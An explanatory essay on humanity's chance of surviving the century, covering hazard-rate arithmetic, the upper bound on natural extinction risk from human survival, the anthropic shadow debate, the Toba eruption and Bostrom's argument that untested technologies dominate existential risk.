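# Humanity's chance of surviving the century and the argument from untested technologies

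## What does it mean to ask whether humanity will survive the century?

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Research on its likelihood, and on other disasters from which humanity could never recover, draws on philosophy, geology, astronomy and the theory of risk. Much of it starts by contrasting humanity's long record of surviving natural threats with its short record of surviving technological ones. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and diseases have threatened humans for as long as humans have existed. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, puts that time at 200,000 years for *Homo sapiens*, and longer on a broader definition of humanity. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, so their record is 81 years long. There is almost no record for viruses designed to kill as many people as possible, or for machines that outdo humans at every intellectual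 task.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that because humanity has survived natural dangers for so long, it is unlikely on the face of it that one of them will end the species within the next hundred years. He suspects that the great bulk of the risk comes from new dangers, which are "threats we have no track record of surviving". Whether he is right depends on several premises and on what "survive" and "risk" mean. Some of the apparent disagreement about humanity's chances comes from people answering different questions.

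### Disaster, collapse, existential catastrophe, extinction

A disaster can be global without coming close to ending the species. According to Baum's (2009) review, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the essay collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Both world wars meet that threshold. Yet Bostrom points out that the wars and the Spanish flu are barely visible on a graph of world population over the past century.

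The collapse of civilisation is a worse outcome, in which people lose most of their present economic and technological capabilities. Billions might die, but others would survive and might rebuild. Bostrom expects that they eventually would, even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery. He seemed less sure a decade earlier, when he wrote in *Existential Risks* that a human race reduced to stone-age conditions might or might not be more resilient to extinction than other animals (Bostrom 2002).

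That earlier paper introduced the category around which the field is now organised. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, meaning roughly the good futures still open to it. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by the permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. A collapse of civilisation therefore counts only if it is never reversed. The EA Forum's online reference entry *Existential catastrophe* specifies that it must also be worldwide. Readers most easily forget the dystopian case, in which the Earth could have ten billion inhabitants in 2100 and still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

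Extinction is the narrowest of these outcomes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers and rejects defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. One difficulty is that every species eventually goes extinct, so Bostrom counts only *premature* extinction. He also takes "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so he would not see a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* gradually changed into another species with lives worth having.

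In a thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With a population of about eight billion, the 99 percent war would leave 80 million survivors. Its death toll would be nearly eight hundred times the threshold for a global catastrophe, and it would almost certainly bring civilisation down. It would not be extinction, and it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors and their descendants never recovered. Parfit thought that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and humanity could use that time only if some people survived.

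An estimate of existential risk can easily be mistaken for an estimate of extinction risk. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom restated his earlier view that it would be misguided to assign less than 25 percent to an "existential disaster" in this century. Retellings have turned this into a figure for near-term extinction. But existential disasters also include irreversible collapse and permanent dystopia, so the two probabilities are equal only if those outcomes have no chance of happening. If, for illustration, extinction made up half of the existential risk, a 25 percent chance of existential disaster would mean a 12.5 percent chance of extinction. A critic who finds 25 percent absurdly high for extinction may therefore not disagree with what Bostrom wrote.

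### Risk per year and risk per century

Natural risk comes from processes that would exist without human activity, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, including technology. The distinction is not always clear, especially for disease. A virus that nobody designed is a natural danger, but Bostrom noted in 2002 that travel, the food trade and crowded cities make it easier for a new disease to reach a large fraction of the world's people. Most of humanity's experience with epidemics predates aircraft. Technology can also reduce natural risk. Given enough warning, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb could probably push an approaching asteroid off course.

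To compare dangers of either kind, researchers use a hazard rate: the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Turning an annual rate into a risk per century takes one step of arithmetic. Humanity survives the century only if it survives every one of the hundred years, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. With a constant annual hazard rate *h*,

risk per century = 1 − (1 − *h*)^100

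If, for example, the risk were 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance of surviving any one year would be 0.999. The chance of surviving a hundred in a row would be 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the risk per century would be about 9.5 percent. Adding up the annual risks gives 10 percent, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails as the annual risk grows. At 1 in 100 per year, it gives 100 percent, while the correct figure is about 63 percent.

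The rate need not stay constant, and with new technologies there is little reason to expect it to. A rate of 2 in 1,000 for fifty years, followed by fifty years of no risk, also comes to about 9.5 percent for the century. The prospects after 2100 would be very different in the two cases, which can't be seen from the single figure for the century.

The question depends on the time span as much as on the outcome. If the hazard rate behind Bostrom's 25 percent stayed the same for five centuries, the total risk would be about three in four. (Bostrom does not assume a constant rate; it is used here only for the arithmetic.) Another philosopher, John Leslie, gave his estimate for five centuries, so the two men's numbers are not directly comparable. The time left in "this century" also shrinks. Nearly 99 years remained when Bostrom published his view in 2002, and about 74 remain now. At the same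 constant rate, the risk over the remaining years is a little under 20 percent, although neither the danger nor his opinion of it has changed.

### Frequency and credence

Some hazard rates come from counting past events. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites an estimate that a body one kilometre across or larger hits the Earth about once every half a million years. Nobody can obtain the frequency of human extinction this way, because it has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it had.

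Most of the figures in this field are therefore credences, which are probabilities understood as the degree of belief that the evidence supports. In Bostrom's version, a credence is roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that either contains a hungry lion or doesn't. Someone outside who can't tell which is true still has good reason to call the cave unsafe and stay out.

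The first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, is a real example of this. Beforehand, there was some concern that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some probability that it would happen. When "risk" is used this way, a new calculation can reduce a risk without changing the physical situation.

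Treating probability as a degree of belief, or credence, makes it possible to speak of the probability of an event without precedent. But a credence about a single event is much harder to check than a count of craters, which anyone can repeat. Two careful people with different evidence can hold different credences without either having made a mistake. If humanity is still here in 2101, that will hardly refute someone who gave extinction a 25 percent chance in 2002, since that person thought survival three times as likely. A credence can still be bad if it ignores evidence or if the person who holds it cannot say what evidence would change it.

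### How the worry about technology developed

After 1945, the atomic bomb made many people fear that humanity might destroy itself. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, gave this fear a more general form in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine. He saw nuclear weapons as only the climax of a longer development, in which technology was outgrowing the space available to it. Industrial progress had made every kind of operation faster. Because human reaction times and habits fix how long most undertakings last, people used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, over larger areas. For nearly two centuries there was always more room to expand into. But by 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe had become too small to function as military units, and the Earth itself was the next limit.

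Later in the essay, which the blog Fabius Maximus reprinted in 2018 as *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century*, von Neumann dismissed banning the dangerous inventions because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He thought even military secrecy lasts for perhaps five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and an authority capable of that could exist only if nations had already resolved their disputes. He saw no alternative to a long series of small, correct decisions. Several of his forecasts failed, including deliberate control of the climate within a few decades, but his argument about scale does not depend on them.

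Von Neumann ended by writing that the most hopeful answer is that the species has faced similar tests before and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through" (reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*). He was appealing to humanity's track record, though he had just explained that the safety factor behind that record was disappearing.

Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) gave a philosophical reason to distrust appeals to humanity's survival so far. However dangerous the past was, anyone who looks back at it will find that humanity survived, because extinction would have left no one to look. This is called an observation selection effect. Leslie also defended the Doomsday argument, according to which a very long and populous future is less likely than it seems if we treat each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom calls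 that argument controversial, but the point about survivors does not depend on it.

Four years later, *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shifted attention to the destruction that small groups and individuals might cause. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, so in practice only states could build them. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the building of machines from single molecules) and robotics would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of far more people. Their products might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off once. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy much, because he thought great danger could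 build up through a series of small advances that each seemed sensible.

After Joy's warning, Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error cannot work against existential catastrophes. People have learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them repeatedly and adjusting, but an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. Institutions that developed around survivable dangers may therefore be of little help. He ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end and included "something unforeseen", because nobody should feel confident of having thought of everything.

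In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees considered terror, error and environmental disaster together as threats to humanity in the twenty-first century, and argued that humanity's fate might be decided within it. In 2009 Bostrom listed Leslie, Rees, the legal scholar Richard Posner and himself as authors who took the danger seriously, but conceded that people who think the threats are severe are presumably more likely to write books about them.

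Meanwhile, nuclear war, the oldest of the man-made dangers, had receded from public attention. According to a passage in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, the chance of tens of thousands of bombs devastating civilisation had fallen a great deal, but the decline might be only temporary.

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* combines these ideas in an account of how the risk changes over time. Its introduction recalls a Saturday in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when Ord thinks humanity was lucky, then describes a period of escalating risk that people can end. He argues that because the greatest risks come from human action, human action can reduce them. He thinks humanity could get through the dangerous period, whereas von Neumann had expected an indefinite run of small decisions.

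## What does our long survival show about natural dangers?

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used humanity's long survival to estimate how high the annual chance of extinction from natural dangers could be.

The length of time that humans have survived is evidence about the extinction risk from all natural dangers, including any that nobody has discovered yet, because humans survived those too. This risk can't be estimated by counting past extinctions of *Homo sapiens*, since there are none. Someone could add up the chances that each known natural hazard causes extinction, but many of those chances are very uncertain, and the total might omit an undiscovered danger.

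### From 200,000 years to an upper bound

Suppose that natural extinction has a constant hazard rate, *μ* per year. Fossil evidence on how long many kinds of organism last fits this assumption fairly well. The yearly chances of survival multiply, and when the rate is small their product over *t* years is almost exactly

chance of surviving *t* years = e^(−*μt*)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1 in a million per year, a species has an 82 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 10,000 per year, its chance is about 2 in a billion. Humans did last that long, which makes the lower rate far more believable.

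Statisticians use the word "likelihood" for how probable a hypothesis makes the data. Snyder-Beattie and his coauthors compare the likelihood of each rate with that of a very low one, 1 in 100 million per year, at which 200,000 years of survival is almost certain. They then look for the rate at which survival would be only a millionth as likely. Setting e^(−200,000*μ*) equal to one millionth gives

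*μ* = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

or about 1 in 14,000 per year. If one tenth replaces one millionth, the numerator falls to 2.3 and the rate to about 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these rates come to risks of about 0.7 percent and 0.1 percent.

To turn a likelihood into a credence, one needs a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before taking the data into account. Someone who first thought rates of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 100 million equally probable should now favour the lower rate by a million to one. Even someone who first favoured the higher rate by 1,000 to 1 should now favour the lower one by 1,000 to 1. Rates above 1 in 14,000 are therefore almost impossible. The 1 in 87,000 bound is much weaker, because equal starting odds shift to only 10 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. A rate above that bound is unlikely, but would not be astonishing.

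The result also depends on when the record starts. The figure of 200,000 years comes from Ethiopian fossils of anatomically modern humans. A Moroccan fossil is about 315,000 years old, although its braincase may be more primitive. The record could also start with the split from the Neanderthals or the appearance of the genus *Homo*.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual rates above this are unlikely | Annual rates above this are almost impossible | The two bounds as risks per century |
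|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.1% and 0.7% |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.07% and 0.4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.04% and 0.2% |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 0.01% and 0.07% |

Only the product *μt* matters in the formula, so a record ten times as long gives a bound ten times as low. But the longest record, two million years, tracks the survival of the whole genus, and *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out during it. A danger that can kill off one human species could be a good deal more common than 1 in 870,000 per year, so the 200,000-year figures are safer to use.

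The calculation assumes a constant extinction rate, but if the rate varied, it still bounds the average over the whole period. Technology, a larger population and a wider geographic range have probably made humans less vulnerable to natural dangers. The upper bound holds without accounting for these changes, because they could only lower the true rate.

### The anthropic shadow

John Leslie objects that only survivors can look back at the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this observation selection effect makes people underestimate natural catastrophes. Their "anthropic shadow" is the set of past catastrophes so severe and so recent that nobody could be here to discover them. No geologist will find evidence that a body 100 kilometres across struck the Earth within the last million years, so they argue that the absence of such a crater can't show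 that these impacts are rare.

They illustrate the effect with a single possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption. Let *P* be the chance that it happens in some period of the past, and *Q* the chance that humans survive if it does. Among the histories that contain people today, the catastrophe has happened in a fraction

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

of them. With *P* at one half and *Q* at one tenth, the fraction is 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11. The real chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. As *Q* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and his coauthors conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

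Ćirković and colleagues don't think the problem affects every hazard equally. It arises where the danger could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, where its frequency is uncertain, and where most of the evidence comes from the Earth itself. Astronomers can look for asteroids near the Earth and observe supernovae in other galaxies, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. Supervolcanoes and some speculative disasters in physics are harder to check this way. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for billions of years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if those collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it.

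If they are right, the bound from 200,000 years of survival might be far too low.

### How long did it take to become an observer?

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall include the objection in their calculations. They suppose that early humans had to reach a stage called "observerhood" before they could date fossils and study their own record. That stage might depend on language, writing or science. They recalculate the likelihoods given that humans reached it before going extinct. The size of the correction depends on how the waiting time for observerhood varies, and they try four possibilities.

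In the simplest model, observers arise through a single chance event with a constant rate, such as a mutation that made complex language possible. The correction is small even if the expected wait for that event is more than 20 billion years. The bound of 1 in 14,000 weakens to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

Suppose there were many human-like species that typically lasted 1,000 years but would take a million years on average to develop science if they survived. Nearly all of them would die out too soon. The few that succeeded would do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, because the slower ones would already be extinct. Scientists who look back on 200,000 years of their species' history are therefore unlikely to belong to such a short-lived species, even after allowing for the fact that only surviving species can do science.

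The same reasoning works when the chance of observerhood rises over time, as it might with a growing population, or when observerhood requires several chance steps in sequence. With two steps, the lucky species in the previous example would typically have a history of about 2,000 years. The correction becomes serious only if the rise is very steep or there are very many steps. If there are 16 steps, and they are slow enough to make a 200,000-year record typical at the highest rate the original bound allows, the chance of observerhood within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion.

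In the remaining model, reaching observerhood always takes a fixed time *τ*, so every species that reaches it has survived at least that long. The likelihood becomes e^(−*μ*(*t* − *τ*)), and only the years after *τ* count as evidence. If *τ* were 190,000 years, a 200,000-year record would contain just 10,000 useful years. The extinction rate considered almost impossible would then rise from 1 in 14,000 per year to about 1 in 720, or roughly 13 percent per century. If *τ* were the full 200,000 years, the record would provide no information about the rate.

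Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that observers evolve on a fixed timetable. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, they put the chance of humans surviving for 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million (e^(−20) is actually nearer 1 in 485 million). Anyone prepared to believe in that much luck should also consider that observers might have evolved unusually fast. To prefer the explanation that humans were lucky to survive, one must think early observers even less probable than such a long run of survival.

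They also point to archaeological evidence that modern behaviour, including symbolic art and finely made tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago but existed in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. Some communities were evidently more than 100,000 years ahead of others, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed schedule. This evidence is modest, because people who make art are still a long way from dating fossils. But the fixed-time model requires an almost exact schedule, and a merely slow or difficult path to science would not be enough to support the objection.

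### Is there a shadow at all?

Later critics argue that no correction was needed. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford compares a planet where a catastrophe may kill everyone with one where it may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would predict. But once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the rate. Crisford asks why the possibility of death should change this.

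*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the most developed version of the criticism. Thomas argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could never have had different evidence. He imagines an Earthling, Jack, and a Martian, Jill, who both study the history of eruptions on Earth. Jill would have been alive on Mars whether or not the Earthlings had died out, so no selection effect can distort her view. If she finds that life on Earth has lasted a long time with few eruptions, she should conclude that dangerous eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history, and the only relevant fact he has that Jill lacks is that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that fact should make Jack think eruptions are more common.

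Whether people are on Earth today depends partly on the rate of fatal eruptions, since we are much less likely to be here if the rate is high. This is why a familiar analogy with a fishing net fails. Someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes learns almost nothing about the small fish in the pond, because the holes don't depend on what is in the pond.

We can check the factor of 5.5 with a small example. Suppose there is one eruption in eleven periods, and the chance of surviving each eruption is still one in ten. We then compare two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or that it is 1 in 11.

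- Survival through all eleven periods is about 281 times as likely at the lower chance.
- Among the histories with survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher chance.
- Together, survival and the record favour the lower chance by 281 / 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

The shadow argument uses the factor of 3.9 and leaves out the factor of 281. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of reading a medical test without asking how common the disease was to begin with. Once both factors are in, the best estimate is the observed frequency, 1 in 11, just as it would be for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses. (Eleven periods is a small sample, so the estimate would still be rough.)

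Thomas makes the same complaint about the correction in the 2019 paper. The paper calculates its likelihoods by assuming that humans became observers before dying out, although this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes all the evidence, the likelihood is the original e^(−*μt*) multiplied by the chance that becoming observers takes no longer than 200,000 years. That chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when one rate is compared with another. Thomas therefore gets the same bound as the original, even with a fixed timetable.

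Crisford uses an example with two guns to answer the objection that nobody should ever learn anything from their own existence, since they could not have observed the alternative. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival provided no information, the player should be equally happy to use either gun for the next round. But keeping the same gun gives about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives about 1 in 1,000.

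Crisford can recover the shadow only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that people should consider themselves random members of a special reference class, one containing only observers at the same point in their planet's history. It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens, or why anyone should choose that class. Thomas's own argument also assumes that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, and philosophers who discuss the Doomsday argument disagree about this.

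Some writers, including Alexey Turchin and two anonymous coauthors, still think the anthropic shadow could hide a higher rate of natural catastrophe. Turchin and his coauthors expect it to shorten the Earth's habitable future by only a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave at least millions of years. They worry more that the climate may be more fragile than its history suggests, so that a small human disturbance could set off a disaster.

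Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. But even if he is wrong and the correction is legitimate, the bound of 1 in 14,000 barely changes unless observers could appear only on a nearly fixed schedule.

### Other species and other catastrophes

The bound can also be compared with evidence that depends less on human survival. Most mammal species last much longer than a few thousand years. If they didn't, our 200,000-year record would look like luck. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for a typical species. Another fossil estimate is 0.4, and studies based on molecular family trees give figures as low as 0.023, though other researchers have criticised that method. Humans should do better than a typical mammal in some respects, because they are numerous, live almost everywhere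 and eat almost anything.

Humanity's closest relatives tended to die out somewhat sooner than mammals in general. The median hominin species (a species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees) lasted about 620,000 years according to the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in it. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. If the risk of extinction was constant, a median of 620,000 years implies a risk of about 1 in 900,000 per year. Some of these extinctions may not have been natural, since *Homo sapiens* probably wiped out a few of its relatives.

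Individual catastrophes provide another test. If a disaster that always caused extinction happened every 5,000 years, the bound would have to be wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these estimates of the average time between events:

| Event | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 years or 1.1 million years, depending on the study |
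| Flood basalt (lava covering a vast area) | 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst (a flash of radiation from a cosmic explosion) | 170 million years |
| Vacuum collapse (a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy planets) | More than 1 billion years |

At the shorter estimated interval, the annual chance of a large eruption is 1 in 17,000. Snyder-Beattie and his coauthors describe this as a breach of their most cautious bound on extinction, although it is slightly lower than that bound, 1 in 14,000. It is about five times the softer bound of 1 in 87,000, but an eruption need not cause extinction. At that rate, *Homo sapiens* has already survived about a dozen large eruptions, and the softer bound would fail only if roughly one in five killed everyone.

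A 1 km asteroid impact probably wouldn't end the species, and some researchers doubt it would even be a global catastrophe. Impacts that raise enough dust and sulphur compounds to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. If the only impacts and eruptions that threaten extinction are asteroids of at least 5 km and flood basalts, all the dangers left in the table occur far less often than once every 870,000 years.

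The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, five major and 13 smaller, or about one every 30 million years. They include disasters whose cause nobody has identified. Most happened so long before humans that they have little bearing on whether anyone would be here to study them. None of this measures the human extinction rate directly, but it would be strange for all these records to suggest a low rate if the true rate were ten or a hundred times above the bound.

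### The Toba eruption

One natural disaster may have come close to wiping out humanity. About 74,000 years ago, the Toba volcano on Sumatra ejected material equivalent to at least 2,800 cubic kilometres of dense rock. Some researchers argued that its sulphur blocked enough sunlight to cause a "volcanic winter" and a collapse in the human population. Ćirković and colleagues considered it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, and cited an estimate that about 1,000 people survived.

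By 2019 there were already reasons for doubt. Sediments in Lake Malawi contained no sign of a severe winter in East Africa, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after the eruption. Other great apes should also have suffered, but most show no genetic trace of a population crash at that time, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions. However, some of the climate records averaged conditions over decades, so they could have missed a short disaster and quick recovery.

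Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) closed much of that gap in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*. They studied Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, where the sediment forms a dark layer in the wetter months and a light one in the main dry season. The light layers consist mostly of diatoms, glassy-shelled algae that flourish when cool, windy weather stirs up nutrients from below. Toba's ash forms a band about 0.3 millimetres thick. A thick light layer and then a thin dark one lie just above it, which suggests an unusually cool dry season followed by poor rains. The layers soon return to a more regular pattern, and the disturbance lasted no more than about 18 months.

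Park and colleagues also estimated how much the eruption cooled the area. A slow natural cooling later in the same core must have stayed below about 2°C, because a greater drop would have mixed the whole lake and destroyed the fine layers. The chemical signal from Toba was about a quarter of the full range in the core. If the signal is proportional to the cooling, the eruption cooled the area by at most 1°C, and their best estimate of the maximum is about 0.5°C. They consider it unlikely that Toba significantly affected people in Africa.

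Evidence from one African lake can't show what happened everywhere. The eruption left thick ash in parts of India, which may have damaged local food supplies. But Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people lived in northern India both before and after the eruption.

Arabia may have been different. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the archaeological record of the south-east between about 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after it, and suggests that Toba might have wiped out the local population. The eruption falls inside the gap, but the gap seems to begin some 6,000 years before the eruption and lasts far longer than 18 months of bad weather, so a long dry period would explain it at least as well.

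Toba may not even have erupted in one enormous blast. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba’s last volcanic activity* identifies at least 17 ash layers in a sea-floor core near the volcano, spread over about 50,000 years. The main phase probably consisted of six eruptions within about 10,000 years. If so, earlier calculations may have assigned too much ash and sulphur to a single event.

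The claim that Toba almost killed off humanity now looks weak. Even if it were true, the bound would still hold, because a population that falls to 1,000 and recovers has survived. But a near miss would be a reason to think the true rate is not far below the bound.

### Dangers that the bound leaves out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their result to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Some natural dangers may have grown. Modern travel could carry a disease to populations that would once have escaped it, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

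The bound still provides some information about these mixed cases. Someone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction has to explain why the danger has grown. For the claim to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the original danger by at least 14 if the right limit is 1 in 14,000, or by at least 870 under the tightest limit. If human activity has more than doubled a natural risk, most of that risk now comes from human activity.

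Humanity's long survival provides almost no evidence about wholly new dangers. Suppose that in 1945 humanity acquired a weapon with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending the species. Over the 81 years since then, the weapon would add only about 1 in 2.5 million to the average annual extinction rate for the past 200,000 years. The bound on that average is 1 in 14,000, so the calculation could not detect the change. Snyder-Beattie and his coauthors conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, and they offer a rough calculation from the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they acknowledge that this part of their case "relies far more on speculation".

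## How does the argument from untested technologies work?

Bostrom states the argument in only two paragraphs of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He doesn't number his steps, but they are roughly as follows.

1. Humans have survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years.
2. It is therefore unlikely that one of those dangers will end the species in the next hundred.
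3. Studies of particular hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, also put the chance very low.
4. People are now creating dangers that humanity has no record of surviving.
5. Humanity's long survival therefore gives no strong grounds for confidence about these new dangers.
6. When people examine specific scenarios, the biggest risks mostly involve future technologies that would greatly increase human power over the world and over human biology.
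7. So most of the existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity.

Steps 1 to 3 concern natural dangers, and the bound of about 1 in 14,000 per year supports them. Step 5 follows from step 4. Step 7 doesn't follow from step 5, but Bostrom offers it only as a suspicion, which he thinks the specific scenarios support. An opponent should therefore challenge step 6, which the passage supports least. Bostrom names biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence, and concedes that no rigorous method gives these scenarios precise probabilities. He adds, correctly, that a risk isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify, but that difficulty doesn't show that the risk is large either.

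People draw at least three conclusions from this reasoning, each stronger than the one before:

- Humanity's survival so far gives no assurance about new dangers.
- Anthropogenic risk is greater than natural risk.
- Anthropogenic risk is high in absolute terms, say 10 percent or more this century.

Human activity can pose a much greater risk of extinction than natural causes without the total risk being high. Suppose that the chance of extinction this century is 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and 1 in 1,000 from human activity. Human activity then accounts for about 91 percent of the risk, but humanity still has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving.

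### What a missing record can show

Every invention lacks a track record when it first appears. This was true of both the zip fastener and the hydrogen bomb, so the lack of a record can't be what makes a technology dangerous. It only removes one reason for confidence that the technology is safe, and the first conclusion depends on nothing more.

Even the first conclusion is a little too sweeping, because a new danger can kill people in the same way as an older one. Smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war might block sunlight much as volcanic sulphur does, and humans have survived large eruptions. That survival is less reassuring if the eruptions were mild, and Toba's effect on East Africa now looks too mild to have been much of a test. For a danger that works in a wholly new way, such as a designed virus, past survival provides almost no evidence about our chances.

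The comparison with natural risk needs a number for each side. The natural side is small: a risk of extinction above 0.1 percent per century is unlikely, and one above 0.7 percent is almost impossible. The bar for anthropogenic risk is therefore low, and anyone who thinks that human activity has even a 1 percent chance of ending the species this century should accept the comparison. The missing record doesn't establish that 1 percent, though. (The comparison is also cleaner for extinction than for existential risk as a whole. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so 200,000 years of human survival can't show that natural disasters rarely destroy it for good.)

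The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that technology also removes dangers. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he points out that even hunter-gatherers would live in "a geological shooting gallery", exposed to asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. Earlier people could do nothing about these threats, but we can now track asteroids and might be able to deflect one, and NASA has worked out how cooling the magma might stop a supervolcano from erupting. In that sense, Pinker writes, technology has made this era "a uniquely safe one".

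Pinker is right about natural dangers, but they were small to begin with. If the natural risk of extinction is below 0.1 percent per century, technology that removed all of it would lower the risk by less than one in a thousand. A single new danger with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction would add more than ten times as much risk as that technology removed. Pinker's point matters much more over long periods. He notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so humanity without advanced technology would probably die out eventually, and only technology could prevent it. This is a good reason not to give technology up, but it has little bearing on which dangers are greatest between now and 2100.

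### Testing the lion's cave

Bostrom's example of the cave that may hold a hungry lion is persuasive partly because the person outside knows that lions exist, that some live in the region, and that a hungry one may kill. If the cave were in Norway, where there are no wild lions, it would be silly for a walker to stay out in the rain just because they couldn't see to the back of it. The two walkers know equally little about what is in the cave, but they have different background evidence about lions.

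Bostrom's rule is more careful than the picture. He says to stay out if the expected harm of going in, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its chance, outweighs the expected benefit. Suppose a walker caught in a storm would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death in exchange for shelter. The walker should stay outside if the chance is 1 in 100 and go in if it is 1 in a million. Being unable to tell whether there is a lion doesn't establish what the chance is. When the harm is extinction, a small credence may justify caution, but that credence still needs a justification.

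The cave is a poor model of technology in two other ways. A walker can usually go home instead of entering, but if people don't develop a new field of medicine, they go on dying of diseases it might have cured. The walker also risks only one life, whereas anyone who develops some technologies may endanger everyone else, including people who voted against developing them.

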